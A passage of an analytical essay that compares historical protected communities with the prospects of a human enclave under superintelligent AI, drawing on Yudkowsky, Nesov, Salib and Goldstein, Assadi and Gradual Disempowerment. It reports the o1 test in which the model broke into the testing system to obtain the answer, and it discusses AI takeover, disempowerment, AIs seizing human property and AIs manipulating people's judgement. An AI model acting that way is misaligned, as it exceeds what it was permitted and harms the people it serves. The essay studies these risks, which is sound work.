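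Armed resistance can also delay conquest for centuries. Portuguese colonists took most of Brazil's eastern coast in the sixteenth century, but according to *Índios do Brasil*, the peoples they called Aimoré held part of what is now Espírito Santo, Bahia and Minas Gerais until the nineteenth. Settlers eventually moved in there too.

A community seems to be safer when it offers something that its protector will need again. The Terena and Kadiwéu helped Brazil in its war against Paraguay in the 1860s, but afterwards cattle ranchers expanded onto land that both peoples claimed. Mennonite farmers lost much of their bargaining power once they had settled the frontier. By contrast, Panamanian politicians need votes at every election, and the Amish pay taxes and trade with their neighbours every year.

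Being able to leave protects people better than it protects their territory. Mennonites won concessions from Russia by threatening to leave, but those who left had to give up their farms. A government can also remove the option, as the Soviet Union did when it closed its borders.

Only the Guna had an outside guarantor with forces nearby. Their self-rule outlasted American power in Panama, so a guarantor may matter most while the two sides are negotiating terms. The international bodies that now watch over isolated peoples have much less power. In June 2026, UN human rights experts ended a ten-day mission to Brazil by promising recommendations on protecting isolated peoples, according to CTI (2026), a Brazilian organisation that works on Indigenous rights. Brazil would risk little more than embarrassment by ignoring the recommendations.

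Public campaigns can discourage governments and companies from breaking promises to people who cannot campaign for themselves. Survival International says pressure from its supporters and local groups led India to drop a plan to contact the Sentinelese and shelve a 1990 plan to settle the Jarawa by force. It also says the chemical company BASF abandoned a $2.6 billion nickel-processing project in Indonesia after talks about the isolated Hongana Manyawa, who live near the mines. These are Survival International's accounts of its own campaigns, and other companies are still mining on the Hongana Manyawa's land.

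### Promises and the officials who carry them out

Brazil has had an official no-contact policy since 1987, but its effect depends heavily on which officials apply it. In 1998 the government gave final recognition to the Massaco territory for an isolated people whom no outsider had yet seen, accepting the traces they had left in the forest as sufficient evidence.

At Ituna-Itatá, FUNAI's leaders treated similar evidence differently. A field team found traces there, including a vessel for storing water. An anonymous source told Brasil de Fato that when the team telephoned headquarters, a senior official's first reaction was to try to discredit the finds. FUNAI then moved Guilherme Martins, who had co-signed the team's report, to its personnel department. Martins called the move retaliation. Survival International accuses officials of suppressing the evidence so that ranchers could have the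 land.

Official recognition does not guarantee quick action either. In another part of the Amazon, a FUNAI team confirmed that an isolated group existed and recommended closing the area to outsiders. Five months later the agency still had not closed it, Brasil de Fato reported.

Lino João de Oliveira Neves, an anthropologist interviewed in *Brazil has 119 indigenous groups in isolation* (Bond, 2025), thinks governments avoid recognising isolated peoples because recognition would oblige them to act. FUNAI, Brazil's indigenous affairs agency, is also short of experienced field staff, so it may be both unwilling and unable to recognise more groups. In either case, the unrecognised groups go without protection.

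Even recognised land needs guards. In the mid-1990s, miners, colonists, timber companies or ranchers were invading more than 80 percent of Brazil's 210 Indigenous reservations, according to *Indians in Brazil*. That figure doesn't measure how serious each invasion was, but it suggests that a reserve without active protection usually attracted intruders. More recently, President Lula has increased budgets and patrols, CBS News reports. A later president could reverse those increases more easily than a demarcation, so a community needs both demarcation and funded patrols.

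### Survival International's 2025 survey

The widest evidence on isolated peoples comes from a survey that Survival International published in October 2025. The organization counted at least 196 isolated peoples and groups in ten countries, treating West Papua, which Indonesia governs, as a separate country. Brazil has 124 of the groups. Resource extraction threatens 96 percent of all the groups, and logging alone threatens nearly 65 percent. Survival International says almost half could be wiped out within ten years.

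#### How it counted the groups

The researchers counted a group if it avoided outsiders and had no permanent relationship with them, even if it had occasional contact. They combined government records with interviews and information from other organisations. They added a lesser-known group only if the country's government had confirmed the evidence for it, or if two or more sources had given first-hand accounts that stood up to checking.

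The researchers did not count groups the same way in every country. In Brazil they followed the official practice of counting each group separately, so eight groups of isolated Yanomami count as eight. In Venezuela, up to five Yanomami groups count as one people. The Mashco Piro of Peru also count as one, although they live in several groups spread over an area nearly half the size of Costa Rica. Brazil's share of the total is therefore somewhat inflated. The national figures add up to 199, and the researchers removed the overlap where two countries had probably counted the same people.

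In 2000, Survival International estimated that there were at least 70 isolated peoples. The rise to 196 reflects better records, so it doesn't show whether the number of isolated peoples is growing or shrinking. Some may have died out while the count was rising.

Other counts are close to this one, although governments have confirmed far fewer groups. GTI-PIACI, a network of South American organisations that work to protect isolated peoples, had records of 188 groups on the continent in 2025. Governments recognised only 60 of them, according to CTI (2025). Survival International's figure for South America is also 188, but the two counts are not fully independent because they draw on some of the same organisations. In Brazil, a Catholic Church body counted 119 groups in 2025, when FUNAI listed 114 and considered 28 of them proven. Both FUNAI figures have since risen by one.

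These counts mostly differ in how much evidence they require. A strict count leaves out people whose traces nobody has checked. A looser one may include groups that have moved away or count the same people twice.

#### How it judged the threats

Survival International is a campaigning organisation and describes its survey as part of its fight for isolated peoples. It says its researchers used many sources to assess the dangers facing each group. Where they could not assess the situation, as in parts of Colombia and West Papua, they left the groups out of the figures for specific threats. The organisation does not explain in the survey how serious a danger had to be to count as a threat.

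Vaz (2024), in *Pueblos Indígenas en Aislamiento y Contacto Inicial y la Extracción de Minerales*, found that 51 percent of the places with records of isolated groups in the Amazon and the Chaco overlapped with legal mining zones. Of the 5,238 such zones, 3,710 were only applications, and companies were extracting minerals in just 162. An application may never lead to a mine, but illegal miners don't apply at all, so these figures miss some of the worst danger.

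The ten-year warning is harder to assess. The survey gives no criteria for which groups could disappear. Its summary first says that almost half "could be wiped out", then that more than 90 groups will be wiped out if current activity continues. Daniel Aristizabal, the secretary of GTI-PIACI, told Mongabay that he did not have enough information to endorse the claim, although he agreed that isolated peoples were at a tipping point.

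Past losses give a rough comparison. In 1957 the anthropologist Darcy Ribeiro found that only 143 of the 230 Indigenous peoples listed in Brazil in 1900 were left, according to Berta Ribeiro (1990), in *Perspectivas Etnológicas para Arqueólogos (1957-1988)*. At a steady rate, that is a loss of about 8 percent per decade. Losing almost half in a single decade would be several times faster. It could still happen, since many of today's isolated groups are tiny and one epidemic could kill nearly everyone in a group. But the warning is best read as a campaigner's judgement of what might happen without better protection, not as a forecast.

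Only two groups in the survey, the Sentinelese and a group at Igarapé Maburrã in Brazil, face no immediate threat connected with their territory. Missionaries are the main danger to both. Outsiders want the land of most of the others. Some of these groups have survived because a government or their neighbours guard the land, and others because few outsiders have reached them yet. The survey does not show how many groups fall into each category.

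### The limits of comparing eight cases

Eight chosen cases cannot give a failure rate, especially when they cover promises as different as a school exemption and a closed island.

The possible causes are also hard to separate. The table lists seven, from the value of the land to having a place to go. Even if each were a simple yes or no, there would be 128 combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. The Guna, the Amish and the Mennonites, for example, were the most useful to their protectors and also had the best places to go, so the comparison cannot show which advantage mattered more. Much of their success may also have come from something else, such as being able to negotiate with officials at all.

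Following one community over time avoids some of these problems, so the Yanomami evidence on enforcement is stronger than the table's evidence on guarantors, where the Guna are the only clear example. But the Yanomami evidence still comes from a single territory, and the same patrols might have different effects in a place with roads and settled farmers.

The most serious gap in the evidence is the communities that disappeared. Darcy Ribeiro found that 87 peoples had died out in 57 years, and his list could not include those that vanished before 1900 or were never recorded. A small people can disappear quickly. One Gavião group in the state of Pará had just over ninety members when officials made contact in 1955, and pneumonia had helped reduce it to 25 by 1961. Some of the 87 peoples probably lived in remote places, fought back or had powerful allies, as the survivors did, but nobody knows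 how many.

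## Why powerful AI systems might or might not leave an enclave alone

In all eight cases, people ran the government that made the promise. An AI protector might have different motives. Writers have suggested that a superintelligence would leave humans alone because sparing them would take few of its resources, because law and trade make peace worthwhile, or because it cares about them. The historical cases can test parts of each argument.

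### The cost of sparing Earth

Some optimists say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so many resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international ban on building superintelligence, disputes this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines AIs surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), in which they would have to leave a hole for sunlight to reach Earth.

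The size of the hole follows from geometry. Earth is a disc of area π*r*² as seen from the Sun, and at Earth's distance *d* the sunlight spreads over a sphere of area 4π*d*². With both lengths in metres, Earth's share is

*r*² / (4*d*²) = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

In Yudkowsky's example, the French businessman Bernard Arnault has $170 billion, and the same share of his fortune is $77. Arnault can easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he doesn't. He could spend the money on anything "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky's point is that whether he wants to matters far more than how rich he is. Even if Arnault handed out $77 at random until he was broke, he would pay for only about 2.2 billion things, far fewer than the number of possible things.

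A superintelligence might stop at a few power stations, but Yudkowsky doubts it because AI companies train their systems on ever harder problems, which rewards persistence, and a company whose AI settled for little would build a more ambitious one. His example is a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The computer it was meant to attack had failed to start, so the model found a way into the system running the test and launched a new copy of the target with a command that displayed the answer. This persistence at an assigned task is only weak evidence of how much sunlight a future AI would try to capture. But one superintelligence that captured as much as it could would be enough to darken Earth if the others did not stop it.

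Two of India's islands support Yudkowsky's main point. The Great Nicobar project covers about 0.005 percent of India's land, which the country could easily do without, but the government wants that island for its location. North Sentinel is about 0.002 percent, and the government leaves it alone because it has no use for the land. Both shares are tiny, so the amount of land India would give up cannot explain why the government treats the two islands so differently.

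The sunlight that falls on Earth is no better than sunlight anywhere else, but the planet itself could be very valuable to AIs at first, when it holds all their factories and computers. The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion applies to an AI that already uses the whole Sun. An AI that has not yet left Earth might have to give up most of what it can reach in order to spare the planet.

### Slight concern and permanent disempowerment

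Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, accepts that AIs would need some reason to keep humans alive, but thinks a very weak one would be enough. He expects "permanent disempowerment", in which humans survive and live well while AIs permanently hold almost all power and resources.

Nesov argues that people treat farm animals badly because they want something from them, whereas an advanced superintelligence would want nothing from humans and so would have no reason to exploit them. It could keep them safe and comfortable with a tiny fraction of its resources, and would need only a slight preference for doing so. AIs might acquire this preference from the human writing they learn from, or from attempts at alignment that only partly succeed. Nesov compares it to how people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most would not want to die out if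 saving it took very few resources and was completely safe.

Several readers were unconvinced. One called the balance fragile, because AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out, while AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. Another cited the treatment of Indigenous peoples and the extinction of species as evidence that humans are bad at making small sacrifices for others, and asked why AIs trained on human data should be better. A third replied that people spend something on endangered species, and that the same fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humans alive. Nesov thinks Yudkowsky's billionaire is a poor comparison, because a billionaire can't pay for every good cause, whereas humanity as a whole is a conspicuous cause and preserving it would take very little of a superintelligence's resources.

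Nesov's argument seems sound if AI systems care at least slightly about humans, but slight concern might secure much less than an enclave. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people would need 800 gigawatts. Earth receives roughly 200,000 times as much energy from the Sun. An AI that cared only whether humans existed could keep them in something like Tegmark's zoo and use the rest of the planet.

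The AI might not even keep humans alive in the meantime. A reader suggested that an AI in a hurry would turn the living world into computing hardware. Nesov conceded that a stingy superintelligence could store genetic data and internet archives, then recreate humanity when it was more convenient. He acknowledged that this would kill everyone now living.

Nesov considers even the gentler version a great loss, because humans would receive almost none of the roughly four billion galaxies he estimates are within reach. He would rather delay superintelligence, for a thousand years if necessary, than accept a small share now. An enclave's residents might not care about distant galaxies, but they would live under an arrangement they could not renegotiate. It would last only if the AIs kept their own values and those of their successors from drifting.

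### Trade between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that self-interest could keep the peace even if AIs cared nothing for humans, provided the law lets AIs own property, make contracts and sue. They start with a game in which humans and AIs each choose either to attack, trying to disable the other side permanently, or to ignore it. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell.

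| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---:|---:|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans are peaceful, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing if they don't. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. If both had stayed peaceful, each would have got 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the exact numbers don't matter as long as their ranking stays the same.

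A promise of restraint alone does not solve the problem. Salib and Goldstein consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted while humans go on making them work. The AIs would accept this only if it left them more than the payoff of 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans would have to keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. The 5,000 from a one-sided attack is enough to meet both conditions, but if such an attack were worth only 3,999, no division would work. The side that grants such rights also gives something up and gets nothing in return, so the other side has reason to expect that it will eventually withdraw them.

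Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs should doubt human promises that are gifts, but an enclave would reverse the roles. A superintelligence that promised to leave humans alone would be making a gift, and by the same reasoning the humans should doubt that it would last. The doubt is greatest for an enclave that, like isolated peoples today, sells nothing to its protector.

Contracts are different because both sides gain. In the second game, humans and AIs trade goods and services. Each side earns 3 from a completed deal, but a side that cheats gets only 2 because a court makes it pay, so neither has a reason to cheat. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Legal rights would help by showing each side that the other means to keep trading.

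This result holds only if the AI is very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more deals. But if each deal counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the discount must stay below 0.06 percent per deal. A small chance at every deal that humans will have nothing left to sell has the same effect as discounting. Past deals don't protect humans either, because an AI deciding whether to attack has already received those gains. Mennonite farmers faced this problem once they had settled the frontier.

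Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could still have something to sell to AIs that were better at everything. They give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant takes a full hour but charges only $300. The lawyer saves $200 by hiring the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. AIs might likewise pay humans to maintain computers, which would free the AIs' own capacity for more valuable work.

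AIs can copy themselves, however, so they are more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. If chips are scarce, AIs can pay humans in food and power, which they can easily spare. If energy is scarce, everything humans consume uses energy the AIs want, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the AIs would then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Land raises the same difficulty. Yudkowsky observes that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. Trade gave Europeans a reason to keep Native Americans alive, but a much weaker reason to leave them their territory.

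AIs might also settle because war destroys resources. In another example from Salib and Goldstein, two equal sides would destroy 20 percent of all resources by fighting. Each would expect to get 40 percent from a war, so both would prefer any peace that gave them more than that. If humans had only a 1 percent chance of winning, the AIs would expect 79.2 percent of the original resources from a war and humans 0.8 percent, so any deal that left humans between 0.8 and 20.8 percent would still suit both sides. But if the AIs could win without destroying anything, peace would leave no extra resources to share. Unlike Panama, which had good reason to expect a damaging war with the Guna, a superintelligence might not expect a war with humans to do much damage.

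Salib and Goldstein mostly have less powerful systems in mind. They think some superintelligences would still benefit from trade, but they accept that rights would make no difference to an AI strong enough to defeat humanity without losing anything. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs considered for rights are that strong.

### Law and the fear of being next

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer law to values* that people should tolerate robots with many different values as long as they share a law that keeps the peace. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* makes the obvious reply that an AI that wanted what was good for you would be far better than one you merely traded with. But Hanson's approach doesn't require anyone to build such an AI.

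Hanson's advice in *Seek Peace, Not Values* also raises a problem for enclaves. He recommends that humans live among robots and use the same institutions, so that many alliances include both sides, whereas an enclave separates them. The Amish, who live under their neighbours' property law, come closest to following his advice. Native American reservations had a separate legal status, which Congress could change without threatening most voters' land.

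Law would still have to restrain AIs that could gain by breaking it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that theft is profitable when the value of the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is greater than the value of anything its owner might produce. By this test, an enclave that produces nothing for AIs is safe only if robbing it costs more than its property is worth.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, sees a further reason for AIs not to rob humans. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that AIs that owned property would want property to be secure in general, and robbing humans would make every other owner worry about being next. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, his does not require humans to do useful work. They could live on rent and investments, which would suit an enclave much better.

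In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi asks why the other 49 US states don't seize all the property in Alaska, worth about a trillion dollars, when they could easily win a war or amend the constitution. He thinks they hold back because nobody would feel safe owning anything afterwards. He also points to Soviet Russia after 1917, where the state took most land and factories and industrial output fell by 80 percent, although a civil war was under way at the time.

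Filan objected that AIs could distinguish between owners who do useful work and owners who don't, so taking idle humans' property need not frighten a productive AI. Assadi replied that newer models would eventually make every AI obsolete, so even a productive AI would fear a rule that let others rob unproductive owners. Filan then imagined AIs so good that nothing could ever replace them. They might rob both humans and weaker AIs, and run copies of themselves on the computers they took. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could go on strike or destroy their own machines first.

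Filan also pointed out that people worry about how AIs will treat them, yet still kill pigs. Assadi said that animals can't understand a trade and don't respect one another's lives, so no shared rule protects them. He argued that humans don't need to understand everything AIs do. A man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's internal systems, but Amazon doesn't steal his cart. Filan suspected that future AIs would cooperate in ways as far beyond humans as contracts are beyond ants.

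Once AIs start robbing humans, the thefts may be hard to stop. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of starting, and that after the first theft the others would have less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of *n* AIs starts is 0.995ⁿ, which is about one half for 140 AIs and below 1 percent for 1,000. Assadi hoped AIs would police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

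The Cherokee example counts against Assadi's argument. He argued that removing the Cherokee was irrational because it taught nations further west not to trust the United States. The removal may have led to more wars, but the United States still took almost all of those nations' land. Even individual deeds did not protect Native families under allotment. White landowners generally did not conclude that their own farms were next, because they saw a clear line between Native Americans and themselves. AIs could just as easily draw a line between themselves and humans.

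AIs could have less need for law than people do. According to the abstract of a lecture in the University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), rules help people work around poor memory, favouritism and the difficulty of coordinating in large groups. Agents without these weaknesses have less reason to value the rule of law. They might still want property rights among themselves, but with better memories and coordination they could more easily keep track of exceptions to them.

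Assadi puts the chance of human extinction, enslavement or a similar disaster at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He worries most about a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and no longer depends on it.

### The British in Tasmania

Filan also asked about technologically advanced societies that had destroyed weaker ones. Assadi replied that conquerors seldom take everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands and titles under the British Empire. But these families helped their conquerors govern, so their survival is weak evidence of how conquerors would treat people they have no use for.

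Assadi accepted that Tasmania was the closest match to what people fear from AI. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. In his account, the small population gradually lost technologies, though he noted that historians dispute some of this. When British settlers arrived in the early nineteenth century, they found no central government to negotiate with. Settlers and Aboriginal Tasmanians killed one another in scattered attacks, and the British eventually moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, a smaller island off Tasmania's north-east coast, where many died. Assadi misremembered its name as "Baffin Island".

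He also called the Tasmanians "basically extinct". The conquest devastated them, but Tasmanian Aboriginal people live in Tasmania today and reject his claim. Some descend from Aboriginal women and the seal hunters who settled on nearby islands.

Assadi saw two reasons why AIs might treat humans better than colonists treated Aboriginal Tasmanians. The technological gap in Tasmania was enormous from the first meeting, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Filan answered that the gap between humans and AIs would presumably become just as large. Assadi agreed, but expected humans and AIs to have lived under the same property law for a long time by then.

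The Cherokee are a better test of whether a shared system protects the weaker side. They had treaties with the United States, farmed in the American style and had modelled their government on the American one, but after decades of dealing with them, the United States drove them out. A shared system may still help, as it does the Amish, but it did not save the Cherokee, whom the United States refused to treat as equal members.

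Partial loss is also a danger. Assadi expects that AIs will eventually own most property and that wars and seizures will continue, some of which could leave humans with less than they were due. A human population might keep enough to live on but lose the land that made self-rule possible.

### The Sentinelese as a model

Some people who write about AI see the Sentinelese as a preview of life with a friendly superintelligence. India could easily conquer North Sentinel Island and gets nothing from the islanders, yet it leaves them alone even though they have killed visitors. On this view, India respects the islanders' right to live as they choose, and an AI aligned with human values would show humans the same respect.

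The comparison with North Sentinel is too flattering to India. India has never had much use for the island, and anyone who takes India as a model for AI should also consider Great Nicobar. Outsiders also can't know whether the Sentinelese would say they are respected, since nobody has been able to ask them.

Others object that leaving people without medicine shouldn't be called respect. If a Sentinelese child has an infection that a cheap antibiotic would cure, a protector that knows this and does nothing looks neglectful. The best defence of India's no-contact policy is that a visiting doctor might bring a deadlier infection than the one he came to treat. A superintelligence could probably deliver a cure without that risk, so it would need another reason to withhold the cure.

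A caring AI might withhold help from an enclave because its people had refused it. But a refusal means little if they don't know what is on offer, and explaining the offer may already change how they live. Communities already in contact with outsiders can decide more easily, as the Guna did about schools and the Amish about telephones. The AI could make its help easy to request or decline, without asking for land or obedience in return. For people who refuse all contact, no policy fully avoids both neglect and interference.

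An enclave would not always be safer if the AI cared more about its residents. Many of the Americans who sent Native children to boarding schools believed they were helping, as did Panamanian officials who made young Guna dance to gramophone records. An AI that cared slightly about people might keep them as if in a zoo, while one that cared deeply about their health might forbid dangerous work, risky sports or a traditional diet. An enclave needs a protector that also gives weight to its residents' decisions, including some the protector thinks are mistakes.

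### Concern that grows with the protector's wealth

In the earlier illustration, breaking the promise became worthwhile after about 17 years because the land's value kept doubling while the penalty stayed at 10. The amount a protector would give up out of concern could grow instead. Suppose the protector starts with wealth of 1,000, which doubles every five years as the land's value does, and will always give up 1 percent of it to keep the promise.

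| Year | Protector's wealth | Value of the land | Fixed penalty | Concern (1% of wealth) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 16,000 | 16 | 10 | 160 |
| 30 | 64,000 | 64 | 10 | 640 |

The penalty and the concern begin equal. By year 20 the land is worth more than the penalty, but the concern is still ten times the land's value. In general, if the land is worth a share *v* of the protector's wealth *W*, and the protector will give up a share *k*, the promise holds while

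*kW* > *vW*, or simply *k* > *v*.

The AI's wealth cancels out, so growth alone would never lead it to break the promise. For an AI that uses the whole Sun, *v* is about 4.5 parts in ten billion, which is why Nesov thinks very slight concern would be enough for it to leave the enclave alone.

The promise can still fail if the land becomes more valuable relative to everything else. If its value doubles every four years while wealth doubles every five, the tenfold margin lasts about 66 years. It can also fail if the AI's concern fades. If an AI is at first willing to give up one millionth of its wealth, about 2,200 times the value of Earth's sunlight, its concern can halve 11 times and still cover that sunlight. Earth would then keep its daylight for about 110 years if concern halves every ten years, or about 11 years if it halves with each year's new model.

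The penalty that the Lakota and the Mennonites could impose shrank as their land became more valuable, so it protected them less than a fixed penalty would have. The Shompen can impose almost no penalty.

The Amish are closer to the proportional case, because they can become more useful to their neighbours as the American economy grows. Guna votes also keep their value as Panama grows richer, so neither community depends only on outsiders' affection.

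Concern for a weaker group that grows purely in proportion to the stronger group's wealth is hard to find in the historical record. The nearest example may be Brazil's spending on the Yanomami, who have little to offer the state in return. But that spending has depended more on who was president than on how rich the country was.

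## How an enclave among AI systems would differ from the historical ones

Even if AI systems were willing to leave humans alone, an enclave among them would lack several safeguards that past communities relied on. It would also have some advantages that none of those communities had.

### Allies inside the stronger society

Historical enclaves had allies among the people who could have destroyed them. Brazil's own field agents pressed the government to stop contacting isolated peoples, and a Lutheran minister's committee paid for the Amish fathers' case in Wisconsin. Governments needed people like these and could not easily ignore them.

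*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains that states have needed their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order. The closest to an exception is the "rentier state", which depends less on its citizens because it lives on oil or similar income. If AI systems did most of the work, paid most of the taxes and ran the police and army, a government could ignore human protesters with few consequences. It might also be able to predict protests and stop them before they began.

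Many humans outside an enclave might sympathise with its residents, but they would have little more power than the residents themselves. The help that some historical enclaves got from sympathetic judges or rival states would then have to come from AI systems. European empires once protected Native American nations because each empire wanted them as allies, but humans might have little to offer one AI against another. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI-written law could become too complex for people to use without AI help. Residents who wanted to sue their protector would then need an AI lawyer, and they could not easily tell whether it was on their side.

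Automation would help keep human intruders out. FUNAI's guard posts failed for lack of staff and money, and an AI protector could watch every river and airstrip without either shortage. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if someone succeeded in controlling them, would not take bribes or build up power of their own. But they would also not challenge authority out of personal conviction, so they would not resist a government that decided to seize the enclave.

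### Nowhere to go

Mennonites who lost their privileges in one country could look for another that wanted farmers. If AI systems held power over the whole Earth, people in an enclave would have no other country to move to. A settlement in space would probably depend on the same systems for transport and life support. Threatening to leave would also give them no leverage, since an AI with no use for human labour would lose nothing if they went.

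Individuals would also find it harder to leave. A young man who leaves the Amish can usually find work in construction. Someone who left a human enclave might find AI systems doing nearly every job, and would then have to live on whatever the protector chose to provide.

Dividing people among several enclaves would protect them from local disasters but not from a change in the protector. Suppose there were ten enclaves, each with a 10 percent chance per century of failing from a local cause such as an epidemic. If these failures were independent, the chance of all ten failing in the same century would be one in ten billion. If all ten also relied on a single protector with a 1 percent chance per century of abandoning them, losing them all that way would be a hundred million times more likely. Mennonites were much less exposed to this risk because they lived under several governments.

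### Waste heat

Outsiders can ruin a territory without entering it, as the people of Gardi Sugdub found when the sea rose. AI systems could do this on a much larger scale, because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat.

Humans use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. One percent of that sunlight is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 60 times current human energy use. If energy use grows by a fraction *g* each year, it reaches that level after

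*t* = ln 60 / ln(1 + *g*)

years. At 30 percent growth this is 4.09 / 0.262, or about 16 years. Replacing 60 with 600 or 6,000 gives the time to reach 10 or 100 percent.

| Growth in energy use per year | Years to 1% of absorbed sunlight | Years to 10% | Years to 100% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 411 | 643 | 874 |
| 10% | 43 | 67 | 91 |
| 30% | 16 | 24 | 33 |

Waste heat equal to one percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs would average about 2.4 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, roughly 60 percent of the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. On standard estimates of how the climate responds, it would eventually warm Earth by nearly 2°C. Ten percent would warm it by about 6°C even without feedbacks such as extra water vapour, and by much more with them. If the heat output grew 30 percent a year, it would rise from one percent to ten percent in about nine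 years.

The table assumes steady growth, which could stop at any point, and treats all the energy as extra heat. The second assumption is right for nuclear power and for sunlight collected in space and beamed down. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because most of the light they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway, but they take up land. Balbi and Lingam (2024) concluded in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that with growth of about 1 percent a year, an Earth-like planet would probably become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy came from a star or from the planet itself.

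Because of heat, protecting an enclave would also require AIs to give up more than its land. Keeping even one island cool would mean limiting energy use everywhere on Earth, so an enclave with a thousandth of the planet's land would still restrict what AIs could do on the rest of it. The argument that humans need only a tiny share of an AI's resources is therefore much weaker while the AIs are still confined to Earth.

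Changes in the outside economy could harm an enclave as well. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI systems might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, and how markets might stop making things that only humans need. A ban on land sales would protect an enclave from the first danger but not the second. The Amish buy fuel, steel and hospital care from their neighbours, but a human enclave might find that nobody outside still made insulin or pump parts. It would then have to make them itself or ask for them as gifts.

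### Persuasion and the young

Any enclave whose young people can leave has to compete to keep them. Amish churches compete with phones and cars that companies designed for the general public. A highly persuasive AI could study a single teenager and keep trying new approaches until one worked.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to become better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in human judgement, much as companies already test versions of a web page to see which holds people's attention longest. They add that societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, and might not have that long to adapt to something stronger. A system could persuade people without being hostile, for example as a companion that offers more patience and affection than a tired parent can. No one knows how far such persuasion could go, and some people would surely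 resist it.

The more children an enclave's families have, the more members it could lose to persuasion without shrinking. If couples have *n* children on average and a share *s* of them stay, the population holds steady when *ns* = 2. With five children per couple, as among the Amish, 40 percent need to stay, while with two, all of them do. If couples had two children and 85 percent stayed, about the Amish rate, each generation would be 15 percent smaller than the last and the enclave would halve in a little over four generations. An enclave with families as small as those in most rich countries would need a steady supply of newcomers.

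Banning outside media would reduce the danger, but young people would then have to decide whether to leave while knowing little about life outside. A rule against AI systems approaching residents would be less drastic, but it would work only if someone could enforce it.

Persuasion also weakens any safeguard that relies on consent, such as the Sioux treaty's rule that three-quarters of the men must sign. A sufficiently persuasive AI could get the signatures without threatening anyone, and the signers might believe they had made a good decision.

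### The comparison with Indigenous cultures in North America

A culture can lose influence even while it flourishes, as Kulveit and colleagues illustrate with many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate traditional work, digital media have spread cultural knowledge more widely, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. In some ways these cultures are more vibrant than ever, but they are marginal within the countries around them.

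People might also gradually lose influence over how human culture develops, even if they had more music, stories and art than before, most of it made by AI systems and chosen for them by other AI systems. The paper argues that this would make people less able to check harmful trends, though it does not treat the change as obviously bad in itself. In the past, harmful ideologies needed living humans to spread them, so they tended to disappear along with the communities they damaged. An ideology that AI systems could pass on would not be limited in this way.

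The comparison is useful because it separates a culture's vitality from its power, but it leaves out how Native American nations kept the power they have. They defended their governments and treaties for generations, often before American judges who could still rule against their own state, as in *McGirt*. Their cultural revival and legal recovery went together, but humans with no such judges to appeal to might revive their culture without recovering any legal power.

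### Laws on living without digital services

People who want to avoid AI without moving to an enclave would need exemptions like those the Amish have. Even with exemptions, avoiding AI may become harder. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some parts of culture could come to require AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

The closest recent laws mostly protect access to a person. In December 2025 Spain passed a law that lets customers of large companies ask to deal with a person. It followed a petition, signed by more than 600,000 people, that Carlos San Juan, a 78-year-old retired doctor, had started almost four years earlier over poor service at his bank. The law does not cover the state (Prajapati, 2026, *The EU is digital by default, but human by right*). Ireland is introducing EU rules that will let shoppers speak to someone by telephone instead of using a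 chatbot (Wilson, *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*).

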